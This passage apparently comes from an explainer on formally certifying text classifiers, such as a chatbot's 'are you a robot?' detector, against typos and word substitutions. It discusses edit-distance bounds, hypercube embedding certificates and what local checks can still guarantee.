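A limit on the number of edits doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. The questions "are you a robot?" and "are you a mother?" differ by one word, but Gros and colleagues label the first positive and the second negative. A certificate that covers every single-word replacement in the first question would prove that the classifier mislabels the second. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning.

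The problem is worse for short texts, where the meaning often depends mostly on one word. To certify even one replacement with the voting bound, the deletion rate must exceed one half, so most copies of the question lack the word "robot". The vote can only be "positive" if the underlying model answers "positive" to fragments such as "are you a", which appear just as often among the copies of "are you a mother?". Low certified accuracy on short questions may therefore partly reflect correct behaviour.

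Longer texts are easier to certify. With LipsLev, the certified news texts averaged 259 characters and the uncertified ones 228. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* suggests that a single character probably matters less to the meaning of a longer text. A chatbot that has to recognise a 16-character question is therefore a hard case for these methods, and a human-checked list of synonyms may suit it better than a limit on the number of edits.

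### What local checks can still do

If the tool is sound and rounding errors are too small to matter, a hypercube certificate proves how the classifier behaves throughout the cube, which random testing can never do. For the proof to apply to the deployed system, the developer must deploy the classifier that the verifier checked, with the same encoder and dimension reduction. If the developer replaces the encoder, the proof still holds for the classifier, but the same question may now have an embedding outside the cube.

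An encoder may return slightly different numbers for the same sentence when it runs on other hardware or at lower precision, and a small cube describes this kind of change well. If the developer can show that these differences never exceed ε in any coordinate, step 1 holds, and the certificate guarantees that this technical fault won't change the label, though this doesn't protect against an attacker.

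When a check fails, a complete verifier can return a counterexample, which is an embedding vector the developer can use in further training. To claim that an attacker can exploit the weakness, the developer also needs a sentence that triggers the failure. The developer can look for one by trying many edits and keeping those whose embeddings come closest to the counterexample, but this search may find nothing.

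Local checks are also useful for comparing classifiers, and the 2025 study used them to compare its training methods. A fair comparison uses the same boxes, verifier and time limit for every classifier, and reports false alarms. Comparisons between encoders are much weaker because each encoder produces different boxes.

Finally, a box can cover a known list of typos. In 2022, for example, Casadio and colleagues verified a box around three versions of "who am i chatting with?" The developer must run the encoder on every typo in the list and confirm that each embedding lies in the box. Testing the classifier on the same list would give the same assurance about those typos. The box adds a guarantee for the vectors between and around their embeddings, but it covers "who am i chatting wiht?" only if that embedding is also inside, which someone must check by running the encoder.
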